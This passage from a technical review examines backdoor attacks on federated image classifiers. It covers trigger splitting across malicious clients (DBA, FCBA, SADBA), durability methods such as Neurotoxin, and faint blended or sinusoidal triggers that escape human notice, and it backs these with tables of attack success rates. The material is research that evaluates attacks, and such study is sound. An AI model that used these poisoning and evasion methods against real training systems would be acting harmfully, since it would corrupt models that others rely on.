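Malicious clients make extra passes over their data, which increases the model's exposure to the trigger without changing the poison ratio. The table gives the calculation for a client with an average number of images, using the settings of Xie and colleagues.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images held by the client | 600 | 500 |
| Poison ratio | 20 of 64 | 5 of 64 |
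| Passes over the data, honest client | 1 | 2 |
| Passes over the data, malicious client | 10 | 6 |
| Triggered images per update, at the honest number of passes | 188 | 78 |
| Triggered images per update, at the malicious number of passes | 1,875 | 234 |
| Passes × learning rate, malicious relative to honest | 5 | 1.5 |

On MNIST, the extra passes mean the model trains on ten times as many triggered images before the client sends an update, although the paper still reports 20 of 64. The last row is a rough measure of how far local training can move the parameters, accounting for malicious clients using half the learning rate. A malicious client on MNIST can still move the parameters about five times as far as an honest one, which gives it a larger update before any deliberate scaling.

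More passes do not always produce a larger update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used six passes on CIFAR-10 but cut the learning rate to a tenth after every second pass. By the same measure, their attacker could move only about half as far as an honest client. They wanted X to stay close to the shared model so that the backdoor would last and the update would look less unusual.

Honest clients have no standard length of training against which to compare these results. For each dataset, Lian and colleagues used the smallest number of malicious passes, out of 2, 4 and 6, that gave four attackers with the complete trigger an ASR of 90%. None of these reached 90% on CIFAR-10, so they used 6. Dao and colleagues point out that real servers may limit the time allowed for local training, which would restrict an attacker who needs many passes.

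### Why the backdoor fades

Once the malicious clients leave, nobody trains the shared model on triggered images. Honest clients have no reason to remove or preserve the backdoor, because it does not affect their own images. Their training still changes the model's parameters, and some of these changes incidentally damage the backdoor.

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a backdoor that depends on a single parameter. The attacker has raised the parameter, and an honest update in any later round may lower it again, so the chance that the backdoor survives shrinks with every round. If honest updates had a 2% chance of erasing it each round, it would have about an even chance of surviving 34 rounds.

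A real backdoor involves many parameters, so it usually weakens gradually. Dao and colleagues think fixed patterns are especially fragile because the model has memorised a link between one pattern and the target class. Every correctly labelled image strengthens the competing link between natural features and true classes.

How fast this happens depends on how much the backdoor overlaps with honest data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor for green cars did worse than one for cars in front of a striped wall, and they suspect this is because green cars are closer to honest clients' data. The grid trigger has an advantage here, at least on MNIST, because it occupies a corner of the image that honest clients do not need for classifying digits.

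The decline is not always steady. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the backdoor accuracy drop soon after a single injection and then rise again without further attacks. They attribute this to the attacker's low learning rate, which produces a backdoored model very close to the old shared model, with few other backdoored models around it. The next updates from honest clients move the shared model out of this small region, but it has already shifted toward the backdoor and often drifts back to a backdoored model. Xie and colleagues saw the same dip with the complete trigger on CIFAR-10. A researcher who measures the ASR only a few rounds after an attack could therefore conclude too early that the backdoor has gone.

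An ASR measured during a multi-shot attack does not show how the backdoor would fade, because new malicious updates keep restoring it. Twelve of the nineteen studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed do not report what happens after the attackers leave.

### Methods that aim at durability

Some attacks are designed to slow the fading. Neurotoxin, for example, is meant to store the backdoor in parameters that honest training changes little, so that later updates are less likely to overwrite it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues measure success by a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack that its accuracy stays above a threshold, normally 50%. In their best-known example, a word-prediction model, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor after 67. Across their tasks, they report that Neurotoxin backdoors mostly lasted two to five times as long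 as ordinary ones.

These figures are weak evidence about grid triggers. The image experiments relabelled ordinary images of one class, or unusual images such as aeroplanes of one airline, without stamping a pattern on them. Dao and colleagues also found that the study used the same poisoned data for training and testing, which makes a backdoor look more general than it is.

Later tests with fixed patterns were less favourable. Dao and colleagues found that the benefit of Neurotoxin and of Chameleon, another durability method, depended on whether the malicious clients all had the same dataset. When their data differ, each client avoids different parameters, so together they change many that honest clients use. Lian and colleagues found that a single attacker using an adapted version of Neurotoxin did worse than the same attacker without it. They warn that their adaptation may be worse than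 the carefully tuned original.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises earlier durability work for relying mainly on fixed patterns, or on triggers that only push an image across a class boundary. It treats an unchanging trigger as part of the reason the backdoor fades, and proposes adjusting the trigger as the shared model changes so that the backdoor task stays distinct from the main task.

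### An early sceptical test

In 2019, Sun and colleagues questioned whether these attacks would work under more realistic conditions. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 real writers, with about 100 images each, and selected 30 writers per round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. They used model replacement, which here requires multiplying the malicious update by about 30, because each round averages 30 writers' updates and η is 1.

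Sun and colleagues let honest clients have correctly labelled examples of the 7s that the attacker targeted, so honest training could correct the backdoor directly. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, only the attacker held images with the backdoor feature.

The attack's success depended mostly on the share of malicious clients. On average, one attacker took part per round when 3.3% of clients were malicious, and one per ten rounds when 0.33% were. Sun and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens once the share falls below 1%. They note that a realistic system for mobile devices might have ten million users or more, so 1% would mean at least 100,000 compromised devices. The attack also became harder as the number of writers whose 7s it targeted rose from 10 to 50. Capping the size of updates limited the attack considerably.

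Their doubts apply only partly to the grid trigger, because honest clients have no triggered images with correct labels. The concern about participation still applies. Whatever the trigger looks like, a small share of malicious clients means long gaps between malicious updates.

### Fixed patterns under standardised conditions

Dao and colleagues built BackFed because attacks and defences were hard to compare. Papers differed in the number of attackers, how clients were selected, the learning rates and much else. Some differences were mistakes. For example, most of the attack programs they examined added the trigger after normalising the image (rescaling its brightness values for the network), but in real use the trigger has to be in the image before that step.

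In their main experiments, 10% of clients are malicious, and the server selects clients at random. The attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. CIFAR-10 has 100 clients, with 10 selected per round. FEMNIST has 3,550 clients, one for each writer, with 30 selected per round. The table gives the average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack under FedAvg, and the lifespan at a threshold of 50%. "Edge-case" attacks relabel rare kinds of image instead of adding a pattern. A3FL, like IBA, computes its trigger from the model.

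| Attack | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 lifespan | FEMNIST ASR | FEMNIST lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 rounds | 65.2% | 48 rounds |
| Edge-case | 46.6% | 0 rounds | 91.6% | 198 rounds |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 rounds | 60.1% | 40 rounds |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 rounds | 97.6% | 299 rounds |

Under these conditions, the fixed pattern is a moderately strong attack. It works without scaling or forced selection, but it fails on more than a third of triggered images, even though the attacker controls a tenth of all clients. Both computed triggers do far better on CIFAR-10, but the fixed pattern slightly outperforms A3FL on FEMNIST, probably because small grey images leave less room to optimise a trigger.

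The edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 has a lifespan of 0 because its ASR was already below 50% when the attack ended, not because the backdoor vanished at once. The fixed pattern lasted 263 rounds, but the server's learning rate was probably 0.1. At that rate, ten rounds change the shared model about as much as one round at a rate of 1, so the backdoor probably survived the equivalent of only about 26 rounds at a rate of 1.

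With scaled updates in a single round, the fixed pattern reached 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on FEMNIST. Both results came from multiple attackers. Dao and colleagues describe all malicious clients as taking part in that round, and on CIFAR-10 there are ten of them, as many as the server normally selects.

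## Splitting the grid trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can have each one stamp the complete trigger on its images, or split the trigger and give each client one piece. In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed splitting the trigger, a method they called the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). They reported that it made backdoors stronger and longer-lasting, and many later attacks build on the idea. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most of the reported gain came from using more attackers.

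### One bar per attacker

In the standard version, each of four malicious clients receives one bar of the grid. With the bars numbered by client, the MNIST trigger looks like this:

```
1111..2222
..........
..........
3333..4444
```

Client 1 stamps only the upper left bar on its poisoned images, and the other three clients each stamp only their own bar. No client trains on an image with all four bars, but the attacker stamps all four on an image to trigger the backdoor in the finished model. Once the clients have divided the pattern, they don't need to communicate.

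Xie and colleagues compared this attack with one malicious client that used the complete trigger. When the attackers took part in every round, the split trigger always had the higher attack success rate (ASR). When each attacker sent one scaled update, both attacks reached a high ASR at first, but the backdoor from the split trigger faded more slowly. On MNIST, its ASR was still 89% after 50 rounds, compared with 21% for the complete trigger.

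"DBA: Distributed Backdoor Attacks against Federated Learning" explains the result by how federated learning works. The server combines information scattered across many clients, and DBA scatters the trigger in the same way. The complete pattern had a higher attack success rate than any single bar and lasted longer, although no client had trained on it. In a heat-map test on a handwritten 4, no single bar changed the model's prediction. The paper took this as a sign of stealth, since each bar seemed to be a weak attack by itself.

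### The gap and the timing

If the model has to combine the pieces, the distance between them should matter. Xie and colleagues tested this by widening the gap between the bars until they sat in the four corners of the image. The ASR was then low on all three image datasets, both right after the attack and later. They suspected that the bars were too far apart for local filters to detect together.

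With no gap between the bars, the attack still worked on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but the backdoor faded faster, so the paper recommends leaving some space. On MNIST, the attack success rate dropped sharply at medium gaps, where the lower right bar covered the digit. That drop has more to do with the bar's location than with its distance from the others, as in the paper's test of moving the whole pattern across the image.

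Attackers can also inject the pieces many rounds apart. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, waiting 50 rounds between injections instead of 1 made little difference, so the effect of an early piece could last until the final one was injected. On MNIST, the interval mattered more, and one value worked best.

### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by matching the number of altered pixels. On MNIST, a single attacker who stamps 16 pixels on each of 20 images alters 320 pixels per batch, the same total as four attackers who each stamp 4 pixels on 20 images across their four batches. The measured totals were within 4% of each other on every dataset.

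The four attackers relabel 80 images and send four updates, while the single attacker relabels 20 images and sends one update. In the single-shot attack on MNIST, the single attacker injects only in the last of their four rounds. The comparison therefore changes both the number of attackers and the trigger, so it cannot show which of the two raised the ASR.

In a footnote to the DBA paper, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that several clients could all use the complete trigger, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had discussed, but they did not test that case. The closest experiment, in an appendix, had one attacker inject four times with fewer poisoned images each time, and its results were mixed, as described earlier. Xie and colleagues considered this test not entirely fair to DBA because the single attacker could attack four times, while each DBA attacker did so only once.

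Dao and colleagues found the first strong sign of a problem, using a benchmark that gives every attack the same share of malicious clients. With random selection and plain averaging, the split trigger had an ASR of 37.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for a fixed pattern with as many pixels in total. On FEMNIST, the figures were 0.2% and 65.2%. They noted that these results directly contradict the original findings and blamed random selection. If the four attackers rarely take part in the same round, the pieces reach the shared model at different times and their effects no longer add up. DBA did better when they restored the original conditions, in which the attackers take part together.

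In November 2026, Lian and colleagues argued that researchers had credited trigger splitting with an effect that comes from having more attackers. None of the nineteen studies they reviewed compares a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers. Of the fifteen papers they examined that use DBA as a baseline, four included a complete-trigger attack with as many attackers as DBA, one deliberately and three incidentally, but none of the four presented it as a comparison with DBA.

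### An experiment that separates the two changes

To separate the effects, Lian and colleagues ran the missing comparison, using four arms. Arms A and B, described in the discussion of poison ratios, have one and four malicious clients, respectively, and each client uses the complete trigger. Arm C is the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). In arm D, each client has two of the bars and shares each bar with one other client, so any three of the four clients cover the whole pattern.

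| Arm | Malicious clients | Bars on each poisoned image | Malicious updates, relative to B | Trigger pixels, relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | All four | 1/4 (expected) | 1/4 (expected) |
| B | 4 | All four | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | One, different for each client | 1 | 1/4 |
| D | 4 | Two, overlapping between clients | 1 | 1/2 |

The difference between B and A is the effect of adding attackers. The difference between C and B is the effect of splitting the trigger, because in both arms the same four clients send the same number of updates from the same number of poisoned images. However, each poisoned image in C carries only a quarter of the trigger pixels. Four clients with one bar each can match the complete trigger in poisoned images or in altered pixels, but not both. The reduced-sample arm B-q4 provides the comparison with equal pixels.

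The main experiment used six combinations of dataset and network, each with 100 clients and unscaled updates. Lian and colleagues repeated every comparison with five random seeds. For a given seed, all arms had the same division of data and the same sequence of selected clients, so differences between arms did not come from chance differences in either. Including later additions, the study has 875 runs.

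The table shows the average ASR of the complete trigger when the server selected clients at random. The first figure in each cell is the ASR at the end of the 200-round attack, and the second is the ASR after 100 more rounds with only honest clients. "Connected" stands for a small fully connected network and "convolutional" for a small convolutional one.

| Dataset and network | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
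| MNIST, connected | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5 / 18.4 | 92.0 / 67.3 | 36.0 / 29.0 | 78.8 / 64.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, connected | 63.9 / 62.3 | 97.8 / 96.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 99.9 / 99.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 | 94.3 / 79.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 | 88.4 / 56.6 |
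| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 | 82.4 / 58.8 |

### The effect of adding attackers

B had a higher ASR than A for every seed in every combination, whether the server selected the attackers at random or they took part in every round. Adding attackers raised the average ASR by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the experiment. The smallest gain was on MNIST with the fully connected network, where a single attacker already did well. The largest was in a later test with 14 attackers on Fashion-MNIST, while the largest with four attackers was 64.6 points.

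With only five seeds, all five would favour the same side by chance in about one of every 16 comparisons, even if adding attackers made no difference. Lian and colleagues therefore report ranges and counts instead of claiming statistical significance. The small number of seeds hardly weakens the evidence that adding attackers helps, because the gains are large and all 30 averages point the same way. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because the team chose the amount of local training that suited arm B and did not adjust it for the single attacker, who might have done somewhat better with other settings.

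### The effect of splitting the trigger

Splitting the trigger among the same four clients had a smaller and less consistent effect. On the fully connected networks, it raised the ASR by 0.2 to 12.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger came close to the complete one by the end of a random-selection attack, but its backdoor then faded faster. After 100 honest rounds, its ASR was 9.6 points lower on ResNet-18 and 16.5 points lower on VGG-11.

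The split trigger was as much as 56.1 points behind on the small convolutional networks, which seems to contradict this, but those averages combine two very different outcomes. On MNIST, arm C had an average of 36.0% and a standard deviation of 49.2 points, so the backdoor worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. Malicious clients made only two passes over their data, which suited the complete trigger but was often too few for a client to teach the model a single bar.

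Lian and colleagues then tuned both arms, testing two, four and six passes. Six worked best for both, and the penalty disappeared. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger was ahead by an average of 4.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and 8.7 on MNIST, although the MNIST results still ranged from 22 points behind to 21 ahead. In comparisons where both arms were tuned alike, splitting changed the average ASR by −16.5 to +18.5 points. The highest figure came from a different arrangement of the bars.

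This may also explain why DBA failed completely on FEMNIST in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. They again used a small convolutional network, and their trigger was only 4×4 pixels, so each piece would have about four pixels if four clients split it equally. More local training might have let the model learn the pieces, but nobody has tested this on FEMNIST.

The split trigger did worse partly because the attackers rarely took part in the same round. When Lian and colleagues put all four attackers in every round, the split trigger still did worse than the complete trigger used by the same attackers, but the gap on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds shrank from 9.6 to 6.0 points on ResNet-18 and from 16.5 to 7.7 on VGG-11.

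The original claim does not hold with equal pixel counts either. On CIFAR-10, the split trigger was 5.8 points ahead of B-q4 when the attack ended and 1.5 points behind it 100 rounds later. On Fashion-MNIST, with the convolutional network and two passes, it was 30.2 points behind B-q4 when the attack ended and 22.0 points behind 100 rounds later.

### Replaying the original comparison

Lian and colleagues also repeated the DBA paper's scaled single-shot attack, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. Four attackers injected in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the single attacker only in round 7. All versions reached an ASR between 90% and 98% after the final injection.

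After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger was 8.5 points ahead of the single attacker, confirming the advantage that Xie and colleagues reported. But the same four attackers with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the single attacker, and they beat the split trigger in every seed, by 12.8 points on average. A single attacker who injected four times nearly matched them and finished about 7 points ahead of the split trigger. In this setting, the gain came from making four injections, and splitting the trigger reduced it.

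The replay did not keep the original learning rates. It used 0.01 for all clients, whereas the original experiment used 0.1 for honest clients and started malicious ones at 0.05. The replay also covered only CIFAR-10, so nobody has checked in the same way how much of the difference between 89% and 21% on MNIST came from the extra injections.

### What each piece does on its own

To find out what the models had learned, Lian and colleagues measured the ASR of all 15 combinations of bars, from single bars to the complete pattern. The most effective single bar reached a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR in models trained on pieces of the trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger.

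The 86% is a ratio calculated from the best of the four bars in each model, not the share of images on which a single bar fooled the model. It excludes models in which the complete trigger worked on fewer than half of the images. The difference still appears in the absolute figures. One bar alone had an ASR of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces and in none of the 60 trained on the complete trigger. Adding the other three bars to the best one raised the ASR by a median of 13.2 points in the models trained on pieces and 76.0 points in those trained on the complete trigger.

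Lian and colleagues also looked for models that needed the whole pattern, where the complete trigger reached 80% and every smaller combination stayed at or below 20%. No model in any arm met this condition, even when the attackers had always stamped all four bars.

A simplified example helps explain the difference. Suppose the model scores "7" 6 points higher than "2" on a picture of a 7, and each bar adds to the score for "2". A client that stamps all four bars can stop training once they add, say, 8 points together, or 2 each, so one bar alone is far too weak to change the prediction. A client that stamps only one bar has to keep training until that bar adds 8 points by itself. If four clients each do this with a different bar and the shared model keeps all four effects, each bar works alone, and the complete pattern, which no client trained on, adds 32 points. Real networks do not add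 scores this neatly, and averaging weakens each client's contribution.

The finding seems to conflict with the heat maps of Xie and colleagues, in which single bars had no effect. Those heat maps show only a few individual digits, and the further examples in the appendix come from round 16 of an attack that began around round 10, so the bars may have become effective later. When Xie and colleagues measured the repeated attack, however, the ASR of single bars did not rise on MNIST as it did on the loan records, so timing may not fully explain the conflict.

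Overlapping pieces gave the attackers most of the benefits of the complete trigger with half the pixels. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10, arm D retained 10 to 14 points more ASR than arm C and about as much as arm B. In every seed, it also did better than four attackers who stamped the complete trigger on half as many images. If one client is missing for a while, the clients whose pieces overlap with its own still train the model on its bars.

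### Pieces in the corners

All these results are for bars a few pixels apart. When Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the four corners of the image, splitting helped on several datasets. The table gives the ASR of the split trigger minus that of the complete trigger, in percentage points, with the same four attackers and random selection. The first figure is from the end of the attack and the second is from 100 honest rounds later.

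| Dataset and network | Bars close together | Bars in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6 / −9.6 | +7.1 / +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7 / −16.5 | +5.8 / +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, ResNet-18 | −1.2 / −7.0 | +6.8 / +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2 / −1.3 | +1.5 / +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.2 / +0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, two passes | −53.8 / −54.0 | −62.9 / −48.4 |
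| MNIST, convolutional, two passes | −56.1 / −38.3 | −63.0 / −35.1 |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the split trigger in the corners beat the complete one in every seed. On ResNet-18, moving the bars to the corners raised the ASR after 100 honest rounds by 28.5 points for the split trigger, but by only 2.3 for the complete one. Placing the bars 8 pixels apart gave an intermediate result, with the split trigger ahead by 3.8 points. The triggers can't be usefully compared on Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-18, because every attack there had an ASR above 99%.

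This conflicts with the gap test of Xie and colleagues, in which the corner layout failed on every image dataset. The two studies may not disagree on MNIST, since the split trigger also did badly in the corners on the small convolutional networks of Lian and colleagues. But Lian and colleagues used only two passes there and did not repeat the test with more. Bars near the centre of the image may also have been harmful in the earlier study, but that cannot explain a failure with all four bars in the corners.

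The CIFAR-10 results do conflict, even though both studies used a version of ResNet-18 and bars 6 pixels wide. In the gap test, each attacker sent one scaled update, whereas in the newer experiment the attackers sent unscaled updates over 200 rounds. Repeated participation gives the shared model many chances to learn each bar while honest training repairs any damage. The learning rates also differed. Lian and colleagues repeated the scaled attack only with the bars close together, so the experiment that would settle the conflict has not been done.

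The gap test also did not include a complete-trigger attack with the bars in the corners, so its low ASR could be due to the layout itself rather than to splitting the trigger.

The piece-level results weaken the original explanation for the failure, in which Xie and colleagues assumed that the network had to recognise four distant bars as one pattern. If each bar works nearly as well alone, the network does not need to connect them. Distance might even help, because a convolutional network gradually merges responses from neighbouring positions. Four similar bars close together may therefore count for little more than one, while bars in separate corners may each add evidence. Nobody has tested this explanation.

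The corner results need more caution than the attacker effect. Lian and colleagues added them after seeing their main results and call them exploratory. Moving bars to the corners also changes both their distance from one another and their distance from the edges of the image. An experiment that moved four closely spaced bars from corner to corner, or spread them out along one edge, could help separate the two. All the results concern fixed patches under plain averaging, not triggers the attacker optimises during training.

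### Fourteen attackers, or as few as one

Later attacks distributed the pieces differently, often among a different number of attackers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues proposed the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA) in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024). It gives each combination of bars, except none and all four, to a different malicious client. Four bars have 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such combinations (four single bars, six pairs and four triples), so the attack needs 14 malicious clients.

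With scaled updates, FCBA backdoors lasted longer than DBA backdoors. After 120 honest rounds, FCBA's ASR was 99.5% on MNIST, compared with 64.6% for DBA. The figures were 79.5% and 70.7% on CIFAR-10, and 57.8% and 1.0% on GTSRB traffic signs. Liu and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels, as the DBA paper had done. On CIFAR-10, for example, each FCBA client poisoned 2 images per batch with an average of two bars, and each DBA client poisoned 14 images with one bar. Both come to 56 stamped bars across all attackers, but FCBA made 14 injections and DBA made four.

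Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra injections mattered by letting the four DBA clients inject 14 times in total, with the same number of altered pixels. The backdoor lasted longer than with four injections, and they concluded that both the combinations and the additional injections contributed. Spreading the 14 injections over 14 clients with single bars had no consistent effect.

Lian and colleagues made the comparison more directly, using 14 attackers with unscaled updates. Giving the attackers different combinations instead of the complete trigger raised the ASR after 100 honest rounds by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST. Increasing the number of attackers with the complete trigger from one to 14 raised it by 58.2 and 83.4 points, respectively. The combinations helped in every seed, but much less than the additional attackers did.

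FCBA also offers some evidence on the disputed gap test. Liu and colleagues varied the spacing of the bars on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found little effect, apart from a small dip where the lower right bar covered the middle of the image. They used scaled updates, so scaling alone probably does not make wide gaps fail. But most of their 14 clients held two or three bars, so the experiment does not test DBA directly.

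The number of attackers grows quickly with the number of pieces. Nine pieces would require 2⁹ − 2 = 510 clients, more than five times as many as the usual experiment contains. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) dropped the requirement that every combination have its own client. Its method picks an evenly spread sample of the combinations, sized to the number of available attackers. For 100 clients and four pieces, the paper lists a minimum of 4 attackers for DBA, 14 for FCBA and 1 for SADBA.

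A minimum of one means that a single attacker can run the attack, not that the ASR will be high. It also does not fit the paper's description of the method, which adapts to any number of attackers between the minimum for DBA and that for FCBA. With four pieces on Fashion-MNIST, Feng and colleagues report an ASR of 49.1% for SADBA after 50 rounds, compared with 30.8% for FCBA. But SADBA also chooses where to put the trigger in each image, selects which images to poison and adjusts local training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how it distributes the pieces.

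## What trigger visibility means and what it changes

Whether a trigger is visible depends on who is looking and which images they see. A client with one piece of a split trigger adds a single white bar to its training images, so each image looks less altered than one with the complete grid. The attacker normally stamps all four bars on an image that the finished model will classify, so splitting the trigger makes no difference to someone who sees that image. The server never receives any images.

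### Three observers

At prediction time, someone such as a guard watching a camera feed or a user puzzled by a wrong answer sees the image that the model classifies. An auditor of a client's data sees the poisoned training images with their labels, while the server receives only model updates.

A person viewing the images or auditing the training data would easily notice the grid trigger, since photographs of lorries do not normally have four white bars in one corner. In many federated systems, however, nobody does either, because client data stays on the client's device and software often classifies images with no one watching. That leaves only the server to detect the attack, and it has no images to inspect, so the attacker gains little from making the trigger faint.

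Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, point out that anyone who inspects a dataset can find images whose content disagrees with their label, even if the added pattern is invisible. An auditor could therefore still notice a lorry labelled "bird" if the trigger's bars were completely faded.

Chen's (2023) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Robust backdoor attack against federated learning*, lists three signs that can reveal a backdoor. The first is unusual changes in the convolutional layers, caused by an unnatural pattern. The second is unusual changes in the last layers, caused by the link between the pattern and the target label. A server might detect the first two in an update. The third is a trigger that people can see when the attacker uses the backdoor. If they see no trigger, they may take the wrong prediction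 for an ordinary mistake.

### Blending a trigger into an image

The simplest way to make a fixed trigger less visible is to mix it with the image:

x' = (1 − α)x + αδ

As before, x is the original image, x' the triggered image and δ the pattern. The opacity α runs from 0 (no trigger) to 1 (the pattern replaces the image) and is unrelated to the α of the Dirichlet distribution. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.3 and the pattern is white at that point (δ = 1). With an opacity of 0.2, the new value is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44. With an opacity of 0.02, it is 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.314. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pixel becomes about 36 levels brighter at the higher opacity and fewer than 4 at the lower.

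Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used this formula to attack a face-recognition network trained centrally on pictures of 1,283 people. The attacker could add images to the training set but knew nothing about the network or the other images. Chen and colleagues blended either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a random-noise image into faces and labelled them all as one person. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target a probability above 0.85.

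The table shows the ASR for the random noise.

| Opacity in training | Poisoned images | Tested at 0.1 | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

A more opaque trigger at test time always worked better. Fainter triggers in the training images lowered the attack success rate when there were only 115 of these images and the test trigger was stronger, but not when there were 1,154. Training at an opacity of 0.2 worked poorly when the test trigger's opacity was 0.1, even with 1,154 images.

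How noticeable a trigger is depends on its pattern as well as its opacity. At an opacity of 0.2, the cartoon looked like a watermark, while the noise was still hard to see. The cartoon also needed much less opacity to work. When Chen and colleagues trained with 115 poisoned images at an opacity of 0.02 and tested at 0.2, the ASR was 83.0%.

Comparing the poison counts with the full dataset of about 600,000 images understates how much poisoning the attack needed. Each person has about 470 images on average, so 115 extra images under one name make up roughly a fifth of that person's pictures. The training procedure also drew the same number of images for each person in every pass. Training was central, so no averaging weakened the backdoor and no honest clients trained over it afterwards.

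Chen and colleagues also tried blending only a pair of glasses into the training faces, at an opacity of 0.2, and testing with fully opaque glasses. With 57 poisoned images, the ASR was above 90% for medium or large purple sunglasses but 7.25% for large black-framed reading glasses. Chen and colleagues suspect that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, the ASR exceeded 90% for every pair they tried.

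### The sinusoidal trigger

Barni and colleagues added a wave of light and dark stripes to the whole image. Later papers call this trigger SIG. For a pixel in column j of an image with m columns, the added brightness is

v = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where Δ is the strength of the wave and f the number of times it repeats across the image. The value is the same in every row, so the stripes are vertical. For traffic signs 32 pixels wide, Barni and colleagues used f = 6 and Δ = 20, which makes each stripe pattern repeat about every five pixels and moves a pixel of brightness 76 to somewhere between 56 and 96. They judged the result almost, but not perfectly, invisible.

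They mainly wanted to hide the attack from an auditor, so they left all labels unchanged and added the signal only to training images that already belonged to the target class. The poisoned images therefore match their labels, but the backdoor is harder to learn because the network can classify those images correctly without using the signal.

The MNIST trigger was a gentle ramp in brightness from left to right instead of a wave. When 20% of the training images of the digit 4 carried the ramp, the model classified only 23% of other digits with the same ramp as 4s. When 40% carried it, the model classified 69% as 4s, and a stronger ramp at test time raised this to 92%. On traffic signs, a stronger wave at test time raised the attack success rate for one target from 26% to 78%, averaged over the seven classes easiest to attack.

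Barni and colleagues conclude that attacks with correct labels require about ten times as many poisoned images as attacks with false labels. They compare their own figure, 20% to 40% of the images of one digit, with 1% to 4% for an earlier attack with false labels. Their conclusion holds if the earlier figure also refers to a single class, which they do not specify. If it refers to the whole training set, the comparable figure for their own attack is only 2% to 4%, since each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST.

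Federated studies have used SIG's wave pattern without keeping the labels correct. Qin and colleagues used SIG with a strength of 20 and relabelled every poisoned image as the target class, so an auditor who missed the stripes could still find the false labels.

### Training on a faint trigger and testing on a strong one

Shokri Kalisa (2023), in another Delft master's thesis, *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*, studied what happens when the trigger's strength differs between training and testing. The main trigger was the SIG wave, with strengths from 10 to 100. There were 3,000 clients for Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for each of the other datasets, and ten took part in each round. One client was malicious and joined on a fixed schedule from the start of training. It poisoned half its images, or a fifth on Tiny ImageNet. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100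 classes.

The table gives the approximate ASR that each attack reached.

| Strength in training | Strength at test time | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 90–95% | 95% | 35% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | below 50% | 80% | 8% | 100% |
| 100 | 20 | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | slightly reduced |
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
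| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A model trained on a weak wave usually responded fully to a strong one, but a model trained on a strong wave mostly ignored a weak one. The size of this drop in ASR is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell to 0% when the wave had strength 100 in training and 60 in testing, but another plot in the thesis shows an ASR of about 60% at a test strength of 40.

The edge filter described earlier helps explain the asymmetry. It gives a response of 4 over a white bar on a black background, and 0.8 if the bar has an opacity of 0.2. A network trained on the faint bar has to react to 0.8, so it will also react to 4. A network trained on the full bar can separate triggered from clean images with a threshold of 2 or 3, which 0.8 does not reach. Shokri Kalisa gives a similar explanation and plots the last-layer activations of two CIFAR-10 models. When the test trigger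 was stronger than the training trigger, a small group of activations reached 40 to 60. In the reverse case, hardly any exceeded 20.

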